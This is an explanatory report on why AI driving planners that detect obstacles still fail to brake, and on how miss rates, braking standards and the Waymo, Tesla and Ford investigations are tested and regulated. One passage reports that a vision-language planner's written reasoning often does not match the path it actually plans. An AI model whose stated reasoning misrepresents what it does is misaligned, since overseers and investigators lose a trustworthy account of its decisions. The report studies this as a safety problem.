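The lowest share of unsafe plans was 62%, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian. The cars were travelling at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 8 metres, while without braking it would travel about 22 metres in two seconds. Excluding the cases in which no braking could have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

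The test evaluates one plan at a time, so a car that updated its plan while driving might still have stopped. But the failures can't be due to unfamiliar objects, because pedestrians and cars are among the most common objects in driving data.

Luo and colleagues used a wider range of hazards, such as collapsed road surfaces. They started with 850 nuScenes scenes, used an image editor to add one hazard at a time, and checked the results with a vision-language model, which left 3,181 approved edits. Human reviewers inspected 168 of these and accepted 163. The seven planners tested drove into the hazard area in 78 to 92% of cases. ST-P3, a 2022 planner with no language model, had the lowest rate, but the rates for the four planners with language models were only slightly higher, at 79 to 83%. In some tasks the hazard area was a zone the car had to keep out of, such as part of a junction, so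 not every failure was a collision with an object.

### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the Alpamayo models' written reasoning usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop for that pedestrian, but the planned path mostly didn't slow the car enough. Alpamayo 1.5 described stationary cars as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 usually planned to keep its distance, as if the car ahead were moving.

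*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Alpamayo 1.5 fails to brake. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's plans entered the space the obstacle occupied. Yet a linear classifier could detect an obstacle from the model's internal image features with an AUROC of 99.8%. How far the model planned to drive depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. On real recordings, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

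In one of their experiments, which resembles the view at Williston, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning sentences that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Most plans at that range already braked almost to a stop, which left little room for improvement, but they braked too late to avoid the vehicle.

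Alpamayo was trained on real images, so it may perform worse in a simulator than it would on real images. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), which tested Alpamayo models in the same simulator, the unfamiliar images probably weaken the influence of vision on the plan. Cercola and colleagues therefore also used 38 scenes reconstructed from real drives, in which the model could update its plan as the car approached the vehicle ahead. The car hit that vehicle in 16 scenes when it stopped and in none when it drove on.

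### Teaching the models to brake

Two experiments suggest that developers can correct much of this without teaching the model to recognize more objects. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained the part of ReCogDrive that calculates the path and left its vision-language model unchanged. They trained it on about 11,700 edited scenes with an object in the way, each paired with a path on which the car brakes before reaching it. An equal number of scenes had the object beside the car's path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake whenever an image had been edited.

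Before this training, seeing the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by only 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards the gain was 41.4 points, and 28.1 points for animals, which the additional training did not include. The team also tested unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed given to the model. The share of safe plans in this test rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The model's score on ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

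ReCogDrive's standard training had made its reactions worse before the researchers intervened. Over three stages, its published score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the gain in safe plans for a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. A developer who looked only at the ordinary-driving score would have thought the model was becoming safer.

Cercola and colleagues left all of Alpamayo unchanged and corrected the path as the decoder generated it. The decoder starts from random values and refines them in small steps, and the correction moved the path away from the obstacle at each step. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that entered the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In the reconstructed scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 of 24 to none.

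A car doesn't receive an obstacle's exact position, so the team also estimated it from the model's own image features. At simulated sites they had not used to develop the estimate, this reduced failures from 65% to 11.7%, compared with 6% when the model received the exact position. They consider it an open problem to make the estimate work reliably on images from other sources.

### The missing record of what the model detected

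After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could list every label and predicted path that Uber's software had assigned to the pedestrian. An end-to-end model doesn't have to produce labels or predicted paths for the objects around it. If it drives into a trailer, the path it chose doesn't alone show whether the model missed the trailer or detected it and failed to brake.

Manalu and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to the path it plans. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance. For AutoVLA, the figure was 187 of 202. The end of the path is a rough measure, because a car that swerves briefly around an obstacle can return to its original line. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning to give a different decision changed the path by at most a fifth as much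 as blanking the cameras did.

The text did reflect the images to some extent, since the models stopped mentioning an object when the researchers erased it. The reasoning can therefore be some evidence of what a model detected and still be a poor guide to why the car moved as it did. Developers could instead log a readout of the internal features, like the one Cercola and colleagues used, but they would have to train it for the obstacles they want to record.

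### Whether larger models solve the problem

Pretraining on more data improves recognition, and it more than doubled FOMO-3D's score for rare objects. ReCogDrive's response to animals suggests that its pretrained network already contained the information that something was blocking the road.

It is harder to tell how well these models handle truly unfamiliar objects. Their pretraining data are so large, and often unpublished, that outsiders can't check whether they include the test objects or images. Editing new obstacles into a scene ensures that a model hasn't trained on that exact image, but it may still have trained on images of thousands of similar objects. Language models can also describe hazards that don't exist, so a car that braked for every hazard its model described would sometimes brake needlessly.

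More pretraining would do little to fix the failure to brake, because that failure occurred with ordinary pedestrians and cars. The retraining results suggest that adding examples of emergency braking would help more than adding new kinds of object. A separate obstacle check, such as the lidar layer in Perception Simplex, could also catch some of these failures, provided it checks the planned path even against obstacles the main model has detected.

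None of these results measures how often a company's cars miss obstacles. NVIDIA describes its road tests as a successful urban deployment, which supports its claim about speed but doesn't include a rate of missed obstacles. Waymo's baseline is a deliberately simplified model trained without the company's internal driving data, so its score doesn't describe the performance of Waymo's robotaxis.

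## Testing for missed obstacles before and after release

ReCogDrive's score on ordinary driving rose during training while its response to a stopped car got worse. Developers therefore have to measure misses directly. They also need many trials, because a rare failure may not show up in a short run of tests.

### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose a system misses each obstacle with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it detects *n* obstacles in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If it does so, testers can calculate the largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

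$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 trials without a miss, the bound is about 0.3%. A single miss in 1,000 trials raises it to about 0.47%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years. If the developer changes the software during that time, the earlier miles count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

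The trials also have to be independent. A thousand runs at the same target on the same sunny afternoon provide much less evidence of how the system will perform than a thousand separate encounters on the road.

A worse problem is that the bound covers only the kinds of obstacle in the test. If a share *u* of the obstacles on the road are of kinds that nobody tested, the system might miss all of them, and the overall bound becomes

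$$(1-u)\frac{3}{n} + u$$

With 3,000 successful trials and *u* at 1%, the bound is 1.1%. With three million trials it falls only to 1.0%, because more tests of known cases don't reduce *u*.

Testers can estimate *u* with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds observed exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 10,000 randomly recorded obstacles include 50 kinds that appear only once, *u* is about 0.5%. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide obstacles into kinds, and it omits any obstacle that both the software and the reviewers overlooked.

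### Weighting misses by danger

Most detection benchmarks count every labelled object equally. Suppose two detectors process 1,000 objects, of which only 20 are in the car's path and close enough to matter:

| | Objects found overall | Dangerous objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 950 (95%) | 10 of 20 |
| Detector B | 900 (90%) | 1 of 20 |

Detector A has the better average but is far more dangerous. Testers can correct for this by scoring objects in the car's path separately and accounting for when the detector first reports them.

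Vassilev and colleagues did the second of these in their stop-sign tests. They required the detectors' average confidence to pass a threshold before the car came within its stopping distance. In metres, for a speed *s* in km/h, a reaction time *r* in seconds and a friction coefficient *f*, that distance is

$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

A car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25), roughly double the distance on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75). At 74 mph it needs 109 metres on dry asphalt and 260 on wet. A detector that reliably reports an obstacle at 60 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop at 30 mph on both surfaces, but not at 74 mph on either.

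A pass mark of this kind treats a detection one metre too late the same as no detection. Impact speed is a finer measure. For a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at 7 m/s² half a second after the first report of a stationary obstacle, the results are:

| Distance at first report | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 95 m | No impact |
| 75 m | 37 mph |
| 50 m | 56 mph |
| 25 m | 70 mph |
| Never reported | 74 mph |

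A test that asked only whether the detector ever found the obstacle would give the first four rows the same score.

Crossing vehicles make it harder to define what is in the car's path. Suppose a truck 20 metres long is moving towards the path at 5 m/s, with its front 10 metres away from it. The truck will enter the path in two seconds and clear it four seconds later. A car 100 metres from the crossing point, travelling at 33 m/s, will arrive in three seconds, so the truck is already dangerous although the lane is still empty. A measure that counts only objects inside the lane would not count this truck until it was too late for the car to stop.

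In 2020, Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed a way to avoid such hand-written rules. They run a path planner twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the detector's list, and score the detector by how much the predicted path changes. Missing a truck ahead changes the path far more than missing a parked car behind a fence. But the score depends on the planner. Some of the driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested planned almost the same path with or without a pedestrian in front of the car, and a planner like that would make a detector's worst misses appear harmless.

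### Track tests with crossing vehicles

On a test track, engineers can aim a car at a soft target and repeat the run exactly. NHTSA's tests after the Williston crash included crossing targets, but most published ratings at the time covered only vehicles ahead in the lane. In 2020, Euro NCAP added a test in which the car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. In 2023, it added one in which the target crosses directly in front of the car, with both travelling at up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

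That test covers the manoeuvre at Williston, but at half the speed, and a car at 74 mph needs four times the braking distance. The target is also a soft model of an ordinary passenger car, with wheels, windows and a body close to the ground, and no long gap underneath like a trailer's. A good result is evidence that the car handles crossing traffic in towns, but much weaker evidence that it handles a trailer across a highway.

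American programmes still concentrate on vehicles ahead of the test car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has used a real semitrailer since 2024, but the test car approaches it from behind, and the institute scores only the warning. The government's New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers, is adding pedestrian braking and stricter AEB tests. NHTSA postponed these changes to the 2027 model year after carmakers complained that it had not published one of the test procedures (Shepardson, 2025).

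### The US braking standard, FMVSS 127

Unlike the ratings, which are voluntary, the AEB rule that carmakers are challenging in court is mandatory. NHTSA issued it on 9 May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, and it applies to new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. About 90% of such vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of AEB under a voluntary agreement, and about 65% passed the tougher tests in the rating programme. However, the agreement covered only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph.

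The standard covers vehicles ahead in the lane and pedestrians. The system must warn the driver and brake at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. In the track tests, the car must not touch the target. The top test speed for a vehicle ahead is 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly and 50 mph if the driver doesn't brake. Some pedestrian tests are run in darkness, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur. None of the tests has a vehicle crossing the car's path, so a new car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for a trailer like the one at Williston.

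Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. Automatic braking must not slow the car by more than an extra 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) in either test. These tests catch crude errors, such as braking for any strong radar echo from the road, but they don't include overhead signs or bridges. A few clean runs also can't show that phantom braking is rare enough for drivers to accept. After ten runs without a false activation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false activation rate is still 26% per run.

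NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It cited IIHS estimates that existing AEB halves front-to-rear crashes and that the pedestrian version reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. Because these estimates come from real traffic, they are better evidence of benefit than a track result. Based on the pedestrian estimate, the systems of that time probably did not prevent most such crashes, whether because they missed the pedestrian, braked late or had been switched off by the driver.

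The standard is legally in effect, but carmakers don't yet have to comply. In November 2024 NHTSA corrected one of the pedestrian tests and clarified the rules for warning signals, then postponed the effective date of those amendments to 20 March 2025. The carmakers' lawsuit against the standard had been on hold since February 2025 and was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

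On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the change as an extension. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, and would add a procedure for checking that the system detects its own malfunctions. It fears that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles under the present deadline, according to its notice, which Land Line quotes. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that safety advocates find the delay odd because the Transportation Department is also speeding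 up the approval of automated vehicles that depend on automatic braking.

### Simulation and fault injection

Engineers can run far more trials in simulation than on a track, including ones that would kill somebody on a real road. To turn the results into a rate for real traffic, they need road data on how often each situation occurs. If the car misses 2% of crossing trucks in simulation and meets one every 10,000 miles on real roads, it would miss about one every 500,000 miles.

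In fault injection, testers deliberately cause an error and observe whether the rest of the system copes. Bansal and colleagues, for example, deleted a stopped vehicle from the main software's output. Testers can also remove an object for a limited time. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 29 metres to stop. If its camera could first report an obstacle at 60 metres, the software can lose the object for about 1.6 seconds, or 47 frames at 30 frames a second, and the car can still stop in time. The developer can then compare that limit with the longest gaps in detection in real recordings.

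Injecting detection errors works even if nobody knows why the detector would fail, which makes it useful for unfamiliar objects. But the tester still chooses the error, and deleting a truck is a simpler fault than placing it 150 metres too far away, or labelling it as sky in one frame and as a bridge in the next.

Simulated images can also be too easy or too strange for the detector. Vassilev and colleagues checked their simulated findings by driving a test vehicle on real roads, but the check was only qualitative. They reported that fog and a low sun harmed detection most and that detection got worse with distance. The direction of those effects is more trustworthy than the simulator's exact confidence values.

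### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

The usual safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a crashed processor. In the Williston crash, as far as anyone has shown, every component worked as its makers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It also covers misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

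Engineers start the procedure by describing the function and the conditions in which it should work. They then list the harm the function could do and look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. For a crossing trailer, these might include a pale panel against a pale sky and a radar echo like that of a bridge. The engineers change the design, or restrict where the system operates, and test the known triggering conditions again. They also search for unknown ones through long drives on ordinary roads, randomly varied simulations and studies of past crashes. Before release, the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and afterwards it monitors the cars in use.

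The standard's aim is to make known hazardous situations safe and to find unknown ones. Developers can tell when they have finished the first task but not the second. They must justify for themselves what level of risk is acceptable and how much testing is sufficient, so two companies can follow the standard and release systems with very different miss rates. It would still have been useful before the Williston crash. Crossing traffic was a known weakness, so an engineer following the standard would have had to improve the braking, keep the system off roads with crossing traffic, or explain in writing why neither was necessary.

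### Waymo's recalls

Since 2024 Waymo has recalled its driving software several times after its cars hit objects that a human driver would normally avoid. The first recall came after two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across the lanes. The software detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. Waymo corrected the prediction software and updated the whole fleet by mid-January 2024, before filing the recall.

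In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The alley's poles stood at road level, with no kerb. According to Waymo's recall report of June 2024, the software had given the pole a low damage score, which is an estimate of the harm a collision would cause. The car had detected the pole, so a better detector alone would not have helped. Waymo changed the scoring on 672 cars and added the hard edge of the road to its maps. The scoring change should also work in places that are not mapped correctly, where the map change offers no protection.

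NHTSA opened an investigation in the same month, after reports of Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles, some of them plainly visible. Chains and gates are hard to detect because they are thin, have large gaps and often hang above the ground, so few lidar points fall on them. In May 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 1,212 cars and counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had installed new software across the fleet by the end of December 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025.

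The company tested these changes itself, and its recall reports don't give miss rates from before and after. If the cars used to hit a gate or chain once every *X* miles on average, then by the bound from the start of this section, they would have to drive about 3*X* miles without another such collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. They would also have to encounter gates and chains as often as before, and not just avoid the places where the collisions happened.

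### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA began investigating it after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one of these crashes, the car killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its most advanced stage of investigation, covering 3,203,754 vehicles.

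The investigation concerns software that should detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver in time. Tesla introduced this software when it began dropping radar in 2021. In the crashes under review, the software alerted the driver only just before the impact or not at all. In several of them, FSD also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", according to NHTSA, quoted in Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

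Tesla began updating that software after the pedestrian's death. By its own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update would apparently not have changed the other six. Checking a change against known failures is useful, but the manufacturer did this check itself, and affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it. NHTSA was examining six more crashes beyond these nine for a possible connection.

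Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from the figures of nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The figures also don't include the number of miles driven in fog or glare.

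In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the agency asked for, among other things, an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the contents are not public. On 6 August NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency had not announced a defect finding or a recall by then.

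### Keeping a system on suitable roads

A company can also prevent some of these crashes without improving the system's perception, by preventing it from running outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to build in safeguards that limit their systems to those conditions (recommendation H-17-41). It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems have such safeguards (H-17-38).

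The NTSB found the other five carmakers' responses acceptable. Tesla sent no official response, but during another investigation it told the NTSB that ODD limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. Tesla wrote that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would act if it found a defect trend. The NTSB, which can recommend but not regulate, classified that reply as unacceptable.

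Tesla's argument is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but it assumes that drivers will stay attentive, which the NTSB and other researchers have found people do badly when a machine does most of the work. The car's warnings were also too slow to help in the Delray Beach crash. The driver's hands were off the wheel for less than eight seconds, and at 69 mph the first reminder to hold it would have come after about 25.

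Restricting Autopilot by road type would have been practical because, as the NTSB noted, Level 2 cars could already determine what type of road they were on. In its manual, Tesla described Autopilot as intended for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the five-mile stretch of US 441 around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. With a restriction, Autopilot would not have started there, and the driver would have had to steer. He might still have been inattentive, but the NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method as contributing factors.

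Under pressure from regulators, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its driver warnings and add checks on the use of automatic steering away from controlled-access highways. NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation in April 2024 because crashes had continued after the update and drivers could easily reverse part of it. No US safety standard requires a Level 2 system to refuse to operate on roads outside its operational design domain. Tesla has meanwhile widened that domain with FSD, which is meant for streets with crossing traffic, so restricting FSD to its intended roads would not protect against a crossing trailer.

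Other carmakers restrict where their hands-free systems work. General Motors limits Super Cruise to roads it has mapped, and Ford limits BlueCruise's hands-free mode to approved highways. These limits avoid most crossing trucks but not stopped vehicles. NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 after Ford cars hit stationary vehicles on highways at night in two fatal crashes. When it upgraded the case in January 2025, the agency noted that Ford had designed the system not to respond to distant stationary objects at 62 mph or more, in order to limit false detections, which are a long-standing problem with radar.

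Limits on weather are harder to enforce than limits on road type, because a car can get the road type from a map but has to measure visibility itself. Tesla's manual also excluded poor visibility from Autopilot's intended conditions. In the FSD crashes, the cameras that lost the vehicle ahead also had to detect the fog or glare.
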